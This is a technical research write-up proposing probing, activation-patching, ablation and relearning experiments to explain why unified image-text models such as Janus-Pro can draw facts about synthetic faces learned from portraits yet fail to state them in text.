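The argument from two patients assumes that their brains had the same general organisation before the damage, which isn't true of these models. Janus-Pro and Harmon, which could draw but not describe, were both trained on pictures paired with new names. Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2 showed the opposite failure after edits to their existing knowledge of familiar things. They also send their text representations to a separate diffusion transformer, which Janus-Pro doesn't have. The two failures could therefore have entirely different causes.

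The experiments that removed yellow from half of the training data come closer to a real double dissociation, because colours did not transfer in either direction within one architecture. But that network was already partly split, and the understanding tests gave it the picture as input.

Even if a single model with a fully shared backbone showed both failures, that wouldn't prove it had separate weights for visual and verbal knowledge. In the earlier two-direction example, suppose the direction for red is $(1, 0)$ in the image head and $(0, 1)$ in the text head. Training on pictures teaches a feed-forward unit to add $(4, 0)$ for a new word, so the model draws red but can only guess the colour in words. A text edit could instead make the same unit add $(0, 4)$, so the model would name the colour correctly but only guess it when drawing. The two cases differ only in the direction the unit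 adds, which depends on whether the training rewarded pictures or words.

Chater concludes from examples in reading research that a double dissociation isn't, as a general rule, reliable evidence of a system's structure, and that each case needs other evidence. For models, that evidence can include ablation, which means switching off parts of the network. In the example above, switching off the unit would remove either skill, depending on how the model had learned the word. If pictures and words had each trained a separate unit, switching off one unit would leave the other skill intact.

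## Probing hidden states for unspoken details

The experiments that established the recall gap measured only what models write and draw. Knowledge Transfer Probing, despite its name, scores written answers and generated images, and Aerni and colleagues report no measurements of hidden states. Nobody yet knows whether Halsey Welson's appearance is missing from Janus-Pro's hidden states when it answers a question about her, or present but not expressed in the answer. A linear probe could help distinguish these cases.

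### How a linear probe works

According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. They trained a separate one for each layer and kept the network's own weights fixed. A hairstyle probe uses its weights $u_c$ and biases $b_c$ to give each hairstyle $c$ a probability, given a hidden state $h$:

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{u_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_m e^{u_m \cdot h + b_m}}.$$

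Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log P(c_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \sum_c \lVert u_c \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ and $c_i$ are the hidden state and true hairstyle of person $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights.

Apart from the biases, the first formula is the same as the text head's, with hairstyles in place of words. But the text head's directions come from the model's training, while the probe's come from examples the researcher labelled. The probe can therefore find a hairstyle along a direction the text head doesn't use.

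### A probe for the synthetic faces

The 600 faces have five hairstyles (shoulder-length straight, shoulder-length afro, long wavy, long straight and buzz cut), with 120 people for each. A researcher would run Janus-Pro on every name twice, once in a request for an image and once in a text question, and save the hidden state at the last token of the name after each of the 30 layers. For each layer and prompt, the researcher would train a probe on the hidden states for 480 people and use it to predict the hairstyles of the other 120. Janus-Pro has already been trained to draw all 600 people, including the 120 held out from the probe's training.

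The instruction has to come before the name, as in "Draw a portrait of Halsey Welson" and "Describe the hairstyle of Halsey Welson", because otherwise the hidden states at the name would be identical in both prompts. Aerni and colleagues used the name alone as the drawing prompt, so the researcher would first have to check that Janus-Pro still draws the right hairstyle when an instruction precedes the name. The researcher should also probe the last position of each prompt, where the answer or the image begins, because a detail may be present at the name but not reach that position.

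Because names and faces are paired at random, the 480 training names contain no pattern that could help the probe with the other 120. Hair colour can't help either, because the dataset contains every combination of the four main attributes exactly once. If the probe succeeds on new names, Janus-Pro must have added the hairstyle itself while processing them, and it must represent a buzz cut in much the same way for everyone who has one. The probe could not generalise if the model linked each name to its own unrelated set of image codes.

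Guessing would get 20% right. With 120 test names, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 120}$, or 3.7 percentage points, so about 95% of probes that had learned nothing would score between 13% and 27%. With 60 probes, one for each layer and prompt, one or two would probably exceed 27% by luck. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the researcher could require at least 40 correct answers out of 120 (33%), or choose the layer using only the 480 training people. Rotating the names through five test groups would test all 600 people and narrow the chance range to about 17–23%.

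The highest score to expect from the probe depends on how accurately the model draws. If Janus-Pro draws 68% of hairstyles correctly, the formula for guessing implies that it drew 60% from knowledge and got the other 8% by lucky guesses. A probe that read this knowledge perfectly and guessed the rest would also score about 68%. If Janus-Pro keeps drawing someone with the same wrong hairstyle and the probe predicts that hairstyle too, the probe is probably reading the information the model uses to draw.

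A low score is harder to interpret, because 480 people are few for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Suppose that the average hidden states for two hairstyles are a distance $\delta$ apart, and that other differences between people scatter each of the $D$ dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. A simple probe that uses the direction between the two averages, estimated from $n$ people per hairstyle, tells the hairstyles apart with an accuracy of about

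$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2D/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta = 2$, a probe with exactly the right direction would be 84% accurate. With 4,096 dimensions and 96 people per hairstyle, accuracy drops to 58%. If the researcher first kept only the 50 directions in which the hidden states vary most, and the difference between the hairstyles survived this step, it would rise again to 81%. The problem is probably milder in practice, since hidden states tend to vary mainly in far fewer than 4,096 directions. Still, a failed probe may simply have had too little data.

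### What each result would mean

The researcher can also train a probe on one prompt and apply it to the other. The table shows the main patterns and the explanation each would support.

| In the image request | In the text question | Same probe in both prompts | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | Works | One shared representation, which gets lost on the way to the answer |
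| Readable | Readable | Fails | Separate representations for drawing and for text |
| Readable | Not readable | Fails | Gating: the question doesn't bring up the hairstyle |
| Readable only after image tokens begin | Not readable | Fails | The model looks up the hairstyle while drawing |
| Not readable | Not readable | Fails | No common linear form, or too little data |

If a probe can read the hairstyle at the name in both prompts but the model can't output it, it isn't being gated at the name. The failure must come later, and probing the last position of the question would show where. If the hairstyle isn't readable there, attention probably hasn't copied it from the name. If it is readable, either it lies along a direction the text head doesn't use, or the text head responds to it but scores another answer higher.

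If the probe can read the hairstyle only after Janus-Pro starts drawing, the result needs more careful interpretation. Once part of the hair is drawn, its image codes are in the model's input, and the probe may be reading the picture instead of a memory. Probing at the start-of-image marker avoids this problem because no image codes come before it. At later positions, the researcher could put the top rows of another person's portrait after Halsey Welson's name and see whose hairstyle the probe predicts. The check is simpler with Harmon because every patch of the image is still hidden on the first pass, so any hairstyle the probe can read then must come from the name.

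If no linear probe can recover a detail from the hidden state at a person's name, the model may still encode it across several tokens of the name or in a nonlinear form. For example, a model could represent a buzz cut as $(1, 1)$ for some people and $(-1, -1)$ for others, and long wavy hair as $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$. No linear probe can separate the two hairstyles, although a later feed-forward layer could.

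### Moving a probe between prompts

A probe can fail on a new prompt even if the differences between the hidden states for different people haven't changed. Changing the instruction shifts the hidden states for all 600 names, partly by the same amount. If that common shift adds 5 to the probe's score for "buzz cut", the probe may predict a buzz cut for everyone and get 20% right. Subtracting each prompt's average hidden state removes the common shift.

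A transferred probe can also detect a signal that a new one would miss. In the example with two hairstyles, knowing the right direction raised accuracy from 58% to 84%. If the signal is strong in the image requests, a researcher can find the direction there and then look for a weak trace along it in the text questions. If the image-trained probe works on the text questions but a probe trained on the text questions doesn't, this would suggest that the questions activate the drawing representation only faintly.

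Training one probe per prompt and comparing the probes' weight vectors is less reliable, because the vectors can be nearly perpendicular even when the model uses a single direction. Suppose the researcher splits the 600 people in half and trains the same simple probe on each half, using the same prompt. With $\delta = 2$ and 4,096 dimensions, we'd expect a cosine of only about 0.03 between the two estimated directions, or an angle of 88°.

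This matters for work such as *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), which trains one probe for what text models know about whether a maths problem is solvable and another for what they say about it. Both were readable in all the models, and what the models said was easier to read. The paper takes low cosines between the probes as a sign that models represent the two separately. To interpret such a cosine, we'd need to compare it with the cosine between two probes trained to detect the same property from different examples.

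### Controls

The most basic control is to repeat the procedure on Janus-Pro before its training on faces. That version was never trained on the portraits, so every probe should score about 20%. A higher score would reveal a mistake, such as the same person appearing in both the training and test sets. The vectors that enter the first layer provide a similar check, because they depend only on the token and can't yet contain anything the model retrieves about the full name.

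The researcher should also shuffle the hairstyles among the people, retrain the probes, and repeat this many times. A probe has about 20,000 adjustable numbers for 480 examples, so it can normally fit even shuffled labels perfectly, and its accuracy on the training people is uninformative. The test scores of probes trained on shuffled labels show how high a probe can score by chance, including when the researcher picks the best layer.

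Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to separate what a hidden state contains from what a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives each input an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe for details of faces could also memorise if the researcher used several wordings per name and divided the prompts at random into training and test sets. It could learn Halsey Welson's hairstyle from one wording and repeat it for another. A control task would expose this, because the probe would do just as well with arbitrary labels. Keeping all the prompts for one person in the same set prevents it.

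Researchers also limit what a probe can compute, usually by making it linear and penalising large weights. A larger probe could extract a hairstyle from a form that the text head, which is itself linear, can't use. It still couldn't guess a new person's hairstyle from their name, because the names are unrelated to hairstyles. If a large probe succeeded where a linear one failed, that would suggest the model still has to convert the information before it can answer.

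Some probes' scores partly reflect how plausible an answer is. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. They measured the chance that it scores a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one, which would be 0.5 with guessing. The probe reached 0.962, but a probe without access to the premises still reached 0.817, so much of the signal came from the conclusions themselves. The face test avoids this problem by using random names, but a probe for film poster details could still rely on plausibility.

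### What text models know but don't say

Language models that handle only text provide most of the evidence that probes can find unspoken facts. For *Inside-Out*, researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every answer in several ways. Their measure of knowledge is

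$$K = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Its answer probabilities ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly, its probability of calling an answer true ranked 5 correctly, and a linear probe ranked all 8 correctly.

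Over the whole test, the probe beat the best output-based score by a relative 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. When the researchers made sure the correct answer was among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%.

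This is good evidence that a model can favour a correct answer internally without being able to produce it. But the probe examined a question together with a proposed answer, so it tested recognition more than recall. In the face experiment, no hairstyle is proposed alongside the name where the hidden state is taken. A closer equivalent would be to give Janus-Pro the sentence "Halsey Welson has a buzz cut" and train a probe to tell whether such sentences are true. That might reveal associations too weak to come up unprompted.

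In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models whose training data is public, so they could find subjects that appeared in it exactly once. They report a large gap for these subjects in the smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, and a smaller gap in the largest.

| Model | Subjects | Correct answers (%) | Linear probe score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Common | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Appearing once | 53.6 | 84.3 |
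| OLMo 2 32B | Common | 92.2 | 72.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Appearing once | 68.2 | 84.3 |

The two columns measure different things, though. The models picked from four options, so guessing would get 25% right, while the probe predicted whether an answer was correct. A model's hidden states might show that it is unsure of an answer without containing the right one. Ye and colleagues accept that the two scores aren't directly comparable and rely on rankings instead. For common subjects, for instance, the probe on the 32B model scores 20 points below the model's answers, which can't mean that the answers contain more knowledge than the hidden states.

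*Inside-Out* also distinguishes recognising an error from knowing the answer, so it compares competing answers to the same question and trains its probe mostly on questions the model could already answer. For the faces, this would mean training the probe mainly on people whose hairstyles Janus-Pro draws correctly.

### Hidden, or only outvoted?

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of this "hidden" knowledge can be read from the model's output scores. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 conclusions to judge, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no", which they call the margin, was usually larger for valid conclusions. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as a probe did.

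| Model | Correct answers | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model was so biased toward "yes" that the evidence never changed its answer. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The 8B model had a different problem, since 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

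The method doesn't always find a hidden answer. In another task, the small model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. After four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was very little hidden information to find. After two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the probe did find information that hardly affected the output.

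This objection doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, because a constant preference for "true" would raise the scores of correct and incorrect answers alike, leaving their order and $K$ unchanged. The probe in *Inside-Out* still beat the best output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The two studies also tested different kinds of knowledge. Villuri and colleagues studied conclusions that follow from a prompt, while *Inside-Out* studied facts that a model has to remember.

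Even so, anyone who probes Janus-Pro should look at its answer scores first. If $w_c$ is the text head's row for the letter of hairstyle $c$, and $h_i$ is the final hidden state at the end of the question about person $i$, the adjusted score is

$$w_c \cdot h_i - \frac{1}{600} \sum_{j=1}^{600} w_c \cdot h_j.$$

This adjustment, like guidance with the name blanked out, removes any preference the model has for one answer no matter who the person is. A researcher could make this check without training a probe.

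If the adjusted scores give the right hairstyles, the information reaches the text head but a general preference hides it. If they stay at chance while a probe at the same position works, we'd have much stronger evidence for a visual representation that the text head doesn't use.

### Readable but unused

No published study appears to have used this kind of probing on facts that a unified model learned by drawing. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports the nearest result, which concerns spatial tasks in BAGEL's understanding path. A single-direction probe was 70–74% accurate in layers 25 to 27. The paper describes the difference between this probe and 22 random-direction probes as reliable, but the difference exceeded two standard deviations only in layer 27.

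BAGEL also didn't clearly rely on this direction. When the researchers shifted its hidden states along that direction, the effect was 7.3 percentage points, only 1.25 standard errors from zero. Removing 16 directions lowered performance by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on control tasks, so those directions weren't specific to spatial reasoning.

Likewise, the model might not use a hairstyle that a probe can read from its hidden states. Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2021 to test for this. According to *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026), the method removes the information that a linear probe can read and examines how the model's behaviour changes. If Janus-Pro still drew Halsey Welson with the right hair after this removal, her portrait would not depend on the information the probe had found.

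## Tests by patching, ablation and relearning

A researcher can copy hidden states from a run in which Janus-Pro draws Halsey Welson into a run in which it answers a question about her. This adds information to the model, whereas amnesic probing removes it. If the answer improves, the drawing prompt activated information that the question did not.

### Copying a hidden state into a question

This method is activation patching. The usual procedure, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes it, is to run a model on a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, save some of its activations, and then run the model on a changed version of the prompt, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. For the portraits, the two prompts could be "Draw the full portrait of Halsey Welson" and "State the hair colour of Halsey Welson", with the six options listed after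 the second. As with the probes, the instructions come before the name. The two instructions should also have the same number of tokens so that the name is in the same position in both prompts.

1. Run the image request and save the hidden states at the name after one layer, say layer 12.
2. Run the question up to layer 12 and overwrite the hidden states at the name with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining 18 layers run as usual and record the answer.
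4. Repeat this for all 600 people, and then for the other layers.

The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{text}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. To take some invented numbers, suppose that Janus-Pro states 17% of hair colours correctly without a patch and 35% with one, and that it draws 62% correctly. The patch then recovers $(35-17)/(62-17)$, or 40% of the gap. With 600 people, the standard error is between 5 and 6 percentage points.

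Accuracy with a written description of the person in the prompt is sometimes a better ceiling than drawing accuracy. If the model picked the right option only 47% of the time with the description, we couldn't expect a patch to do much better. Measured against that ceiling, the same 18-point improvement recovers 60% of the gap, so researchers should report the accuracies along with the ratio.

The ratio is useless when there is no gap between drawing and stating, as with the flags that BAGEL could neither draw nor state in the tests by Li and colleagues. If the model states a fact more often than it draws it, as GLM-Omni did with the larger country, a patch that improves its answers gives a negative recovery.

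A patch can raise the score of "blue" without changing the model's answer, so researchers often replace the accuracies in the formula with the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

### Whose hair colour does the patch carry?

If the patch works, the image request must have put the hair colour into a form that the later text layers can use, so gating would explain the original failure. If the patch fails, the copied states may have held the colour in a direction that the text head doesn't use, or not at all.

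A second patch can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher copies the states at the name from a request for one person's image into a request for another's. If the portrait takes on the first person's hair colour, the states carry hair colour, at least for drawing. If the same states still don't affect written answers, that is good evidence of separate representations.

Patching in states from another name also helps to interpret a successful patch. Suppose the researcher copies states from an image request for a black-haired person into the question about Halsey Welson. If the answer becomes "black", the states carried that person's hair colour. If it becomes "blue", they probably carried only a general signal to prepare for drawing, and the colour came from what later positions had already copied from Halsey's own name.

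Copying states from a text question about the black-haired person gives a baseline. This also puts the other name into the question, but it shouldn't make "black" more likely if text questions don't make the model retrieve anyone's appearance.

The researcher can also test gating without copying anyone's appearance. For each of the 600 people, the researcher subtracts the hidden state at the name in the question from the hidden state at the same name in the image request. The average of these differences contains almost nothing about Halsey, and the researcher adds it to the hidden state at her name in the question about her. If the model then says "blue", her hair colour was already stored where the model could retrieve it to answer the question.

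*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a text model on 32 maths word problems. The researchers copied activations from runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it. Activations from the same problem had the strongest effect, those from a different problem had a weaker one, and random activations didn't reproduce the improvement. Some of the effect must therefore have come from something the problems had in common, which is why a patch from another name is an important control.

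### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

If Halsey's appearance forms too late in the network, a patch at the same layer may not help, because the appearance could form just as late in the image request. The researcher could instead use the method that Biran and colleagues used for two-hop questions. This would mean running the text question, saving the hidden state at the name after layer 22, then running the question again and inserting the saved state after layer 8.

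A model with 30 layers has 435 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one. Counting a person as a success if any pair gives the right colour would be a mistake, because someone who guessed among six colours 20 times would be right at least once about 97% of the time. The researcher should choose one pair using half of the people and test that pair on the other half.

A state from layer 22 may also be unusable at layer 8 because hidden states differ in average and scale between layers. V-LENS, the method in *The Elephant in the Question*, corrects for this. It subtracts the source layer's average, matches the state's spread and length to those at the destination, and adds the destination's average. When questions didn't name the object they were about, pictures from the adjusted states showed it 33% of the time across three models, compared with 25% for states copied unchanged. When the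 researchers left out only the subtraction, BAGEL's score fell from 10 of 35 to zero. A failed patch between layers is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher has corrected for these differences.

The results from models that answer questions about pictures are mixed. Venhoff and colleagues tested each of three LLaVA-style models on questions that it had answered wrongly but its original language model had answered correctly. Before patching, the models therefore scored 0% on these questions and their original language models scored 100%, so the share of the gap recovered was the share of questions answered correctly after patching.

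| What the researchers inserted | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Early-layer outputs from the original language model, at a selected position | 35% |
| The same kind of outputs, at a random position | 16% |
| The model's own later hidden states, in earlier layers | 13% |

The last row shows the direct test of whether recognition comes too late, which was the least successful. With 100 questions per model, the difference between 13% and 16% could easily be chance. The 35% is clearly higher, but the researchers chose the position where they estimated that the outputs would most raise the score of the language model's answer. Because that answer was correct for every question in the test, this choice favoured a high result.

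Nikankin and colleagues had more success with the same method in newer models. It closed about a third of the gap between pictures and text, but it hardly helped with factual recall.

### Where to patch

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on pictures with an unexpected property, such as a blue banana, and patched in hidden states from runs on normal pictures, such as a yellow banana. Patching every token position changed 60–84% of the answers from what the picture showed to what the model would expect, while patching only the text positions changed 0–2%. A researcher who patched only the text could have concluded that hidden states at the patched layer had no effect on the answer.

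The right positions also depend on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. When these models answered questions about relations between objects, visual information passed from the image tokens to the words of the question and then to the last position. In recognition tasks, the information bypassed the words of the question.

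A question about Halsey Welson has no image tokens, so the most obvious place to patch is her name. The researcher should also patch the words after it and the last position, because Janus-Pro may retrieve her hair colour in an image request only when it starts to produce image codes. The states at her name would then contain nothing useful to copy.

### Patches in unified models

V-LENS is a patch in the opposite direction, from text into a drawing request. Its results are easier to interpret when the researchers insert the state late in the network. In Janus-Pro they insert it at layer 8 of 30, so the model could still look up a person's appearance from the name in the later layers. In Show-o2, a unified model that processes text and image tokens in one transformer, they insert it at layer 27 of 28. If a state from a question about Halsey produced blue hair when inserted that late, the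 state probably already contained the colour.

The pictures also showed things that text readouts of the same states missed. For questions such as "Which continent does the biggest land animal live on?", the picture at the last word of the description ("animal") showed the unnamed object at least two thirds of the time in all five models. Three methods that translate hidden states into words put the object among their ten most likely words for at most four questions per model. This fits the idea that a state can hold something in a form better suited to drawing than to naming. However, the models answered these questions correctly, so the information reached the text output.

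The closest published result to the proposed patch comes from a further experiment on Show-o2. The researchers trained the model so that V-LENS pictures of a story's subject showed the right outcome, for example brown bread after three minutes in a toaster. The model got no practice giving the written answer, in this case "brown" or "white". The researchers counted a story as correct only if the model answered correctly with the options in both orders.

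| Training | Show-o2, correct answers | HunyuanImage-3.0, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 40.0% |
| Pictures of the wrong outcome | 34.6% | 47.5% |
| Pictures of the right outcome | 49.6% | 50.8% |

In Show-o2, only the right pictures helped, although results varied a lot across the three training runs (standard deviation 9.5 percentage points). In HunyuanImage-3.0, the wrong pictures helped nearly as much as the right ones, so most of the gain probably had little to do with what the pictures showed.

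The researchers then copied the subject's hidden states from the trained Show-o2 into the original at every layer. On a second set of 56 stories, correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49, and the patch transferred 21–39% of the gain in the margin between the two answers. So training on pictures had changed the hidden states in a way that the original model could use to answer in text. Because the researchers copied whole states, they can't tell whether the visible colour or something else in those states improved the answers. The stories also give the model what it needs to work out the colour, whereas it has to recall Halsey's hair colour from memory.

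### Removing the units needed for drawing or stating

Ablation can show whether drawing and stating depend on the same units. To find the drawing units, the researcher estimates, for each feed-forward unit, how much less likely the codes for blue hair would become if that unit took the value it has for a black-haired person. The units with the largest effects form the drawing set. The researcher finds the stating set the same way, using the score of the word "blue" instead.

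Janus-Pro states the attributes in the portraits with close to chance accuracy, so it may have no units for stating them, and ablation can't make its answers noticeably worse. The researcher would first have to use text to teach it the hair colours of 300 of the 600 people. They could then use half of these 300 to find the units and the other half to measure the damage from ablation.

The table shows invented results for a model that uses different units for the two tasks.

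| Units removed | Drawn correctly | Stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 60% |
| Drawing set | 31% | 57% |
| Stating set | 60% | 28% |
| Random sets of equal size | 61% | 58% |

Each accuracy comes from 150 people and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the small drops could be due to chance. If removing the drawing set had also reduced stating accuracy to 30%, that would have shown that the two tasks share important units.

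Ablating random sets of units shows how much damage to expect from removing that many units. Each random set should have the same number of units in each layer as the set it is compared with, because important units may cluster in a few layers, where removing units may do more harm. Many random sets are better than one, since a single set could include an important unit by chance.

Random sets also matter when a researcher only compares which units are in each set. Nikankin and colleagues measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. If $O$ is the observed overlap and $O_R$ the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes, their corrected value is

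$$\frac{O - O_R}{1 - O_R}.$$

Random circuits as large as theirs, with 7% and 15% of the components, would overlap by about 5%, so the correction would reduce a raw overlap of 5% to zero.

The result also depends on how the researcher removes a unit. Setting it to zero removes everything it contributes, including to faces in general, so Janus-Pro might draw Halsey badly for reasons unrelated to her hair colour. Replacing its value with the one it has for another person removes mainly what distinguishes the two people. Even then, other units may compensate, and opposite deficits wouldn't prove that the model has two separate systems, for the same reasons that apply to the text edits of Gao and colleagues.

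In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between chosen tokens, rather than removing units, in models processing images. Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained on images and text together from the start, passed much of the visual information to text through a single token at the end of the image. In the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, that token received 40–50% of the attention from text to the image in layers 2 to 6. When the researchers prevented text from attending to it, performance dropped sharply on classification, captioning and questions about images. The original Janus and VILA-U, both built on existing language models, spread the information over many image tokens.

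These results don't bear directly on verbal recall, which involves no picture. But blocking attention could show how Janus-Pro uses a name while it draws. A researcher could prevent all image codes after the first 100 from attending to Halsey's name. If the rest of the portrait still had the right attributes, the model would be relying mostly on the part it had already drawn. If attributes that weren't yet visible came out wrong, the model must normally attend to the name again to get them.

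### Relearning a missing colour

A model that can draw a colour or shape but can't name it in a picture might still learn to name it more easily. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests this by training the CLEVR models with this gap for another 2,000 steps on data that included the concept in both drawing and naming tasks, and testing them every 200 steps. It compares them with models that had never been trained on the concept in either task.

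The models with drawing experience learned to answer questions about the concept faster for all four concepts tested (red, yellow, cylinder and sphere). Their accuracy, averaged over the tests, was 0.133 to 0.273 higher. If accuracy in both groups rose in a straight line from zero to 100% and then stayed there, these gains would mean reaching 100% about 530 to 1,090 steps sooner.

In the other direction, models that had met a colour only in captions and questions learned to draw it no faster than models that had never met it, and the benefit for shapes was small. The experiment used only one random seed, so we don't know how much the learning curves would vary between runs. However, the benefit in the first direction was consistent across all four concepts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

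The researchers conclude that learning to draw leaves a model with useful knowledge that it can't immediately express. This knowledge may only be a more distinct representation of yellow, without a link between the look of yellow and the word "yellow".

Suppose that a yellow object produces a feature of strength $f$ in the hidden state, and that a weight $w$ connects this feature to the word. The word's score is $fw$. If $w$ starts at zero, there is no link at all. When training rewards the word "yellow", a step with learning rate $\eta$ raises $w$ by about $\eta f(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of the word. The score therefore rises by about

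$$\eta f^2 (1-p).$$

If drawing practice has doubled $f$, the score rises four times as fast at first, although both models start without a link.

In the default setup, a fixed encoder turned each picture into the same vectors for both groups, so any difference in $f$ must have come from the rest of the network. The models with drawing experience had also seen the word "yellow" in prompts, which may have made it easier to learn as an answer. The questions again came with a picture, so the experiment didn't test recall from a name.

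### True pairs and shuffled pairs

A better test would keep the visual features and the words the same and change only how they are paired. The researcher would make two copies of a version of Janus-Pro that can already draw the 600 people. Both copies would then learn written hair colours for the same 300 people, 50 for each colour. The first copy would learn the true colours, and the second would learn the same colours shuffled among the people.

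The shuffling should divide the 50 people with blue hair equally among the other five colour words, with ten people for each, and do the same for the other hair colours. Then nobody keeps their true colour, and no single translation from hair colour to word works. If everyone with blue hair became "black" instead, the second copy could learn that consistent but wrong translation, perhaps as quickly as the right one.

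Suppose that after three passes through the data, the first copy gets 70% of its colours right and the second gets 45% (both figures are invented). The copies have the same visual features and were trained on the same names and words equally often, so the 25-point difference must depend on what the model learned from the portraits. As a check, the researcher would repeat the test on the version of Janus-Pro from before the portrait training. That version should learn the true and shuffled colours equally fast, because the names are random.

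The difference could arise because the portraits help with the true colours or because they interfere with the false ones. Teaching colours for names that the model has never drawn would help distinguish these explanations. Either result would be evidence that text training can access the link between a name and a hair colour.

Testing the first copy on the other 300 people would show what kind of link it is. If the copy could also state their hair colours, it must have learned a general translation from its visual representations to words. If it couldn't, each name may already have had its own connection to the right word, but one too weak to affect the answers.

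If the link is stored only in weights that the model doesn't use for text, as it could be in BAGEL's generation expert, both copies should learn at the same speed. A strong gate could also hide an advantage at first, because a feed-forward unit that stays inactive during the question receives no training signal through its output and can't help until something else activates it.

The CLEVR experiment could use a similar comparison. The researchers would leave red and yellow out of the captions and questions but keep them in the drawing data. During relearning, they would train one model with the correct words and another with "red" and "yellow" swapped. Both models would have the same features and would have learned both words from drawing prompts, so faster learning with the correct words would point to a stored link.

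### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the main explanations. Each of the two kinds of separate representation has its own row, as does each of the two effects of the number of steps. The predictions in the ablation column are for a model that has learned to state some of the facts it can draw. "Data" marks predictions that Li and colleagues' results bear on.

| Explanation | Probe on the question | Same-layer patch from the image request | Removing the drawing units | Relearning with true or shuffled pairs | Written answers for half the entities | Drawing first |
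|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Finds nothing | Little gain | Stating survives | Same speed | Little gain on the other half (data) | Gain (data) |
| Separate directions | Finds the detail | Little gain | Stating suffers | True pairs faster | Gain (data) | Gain (data) |
| Gating | Finds nothing | Large gain | Stating suffers | True pairs faster, perhaps after a delay | Gain (data) | Gain (data) |
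| Appearance forms too late | Finds the detail in late layers | Little gain, unless moved to an earlier layer | Stating suffers | True pairs faster | Gain (data) | Gain (data) |
| Weak memory that adds up | Finds a faint trace | Little gain | Stating suffers | True pairs slightly faster | Little gain (data) | Gain (data) |
| Missing training signal | Either result | Either result | Either result | Either result | Gain (data) | Gain (data) |

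The written-answer results for half the entities don't consistently support one row of the table. BAGEL scored close to chance, as expected with separate weights. But SenseNova-U1, which also has separate transformer blocks, learned to state nearly all the larger countries and most badge shapes. Either its text weights had also stored those facts, or separate weights aren't the main obstacle for facts of that kind. The relearning column is empty because the published CLEVR experiment didn't include shuffled pairs, so its result could come from better features alone.

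No single test distinguishes a missing training signal from separate directions, gating or an appearance that forms too late. The missing signal could have caused any of the other three, and all four explanations predict a gain in both columns with data. Separate directions and a late appearance are also hard to tell apart, because a separate direction may form late. A successful patch from a late layer to an earlier one would favour the late appearance, but both would remain possible if the patch failed.

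Gating and separate directions can also occur together. The probe would then find nothing in the question and the patch wouldn't help, as with separate weights. Ablation could still distinguish the two cases, but only after the model had learned to state some of the facts.
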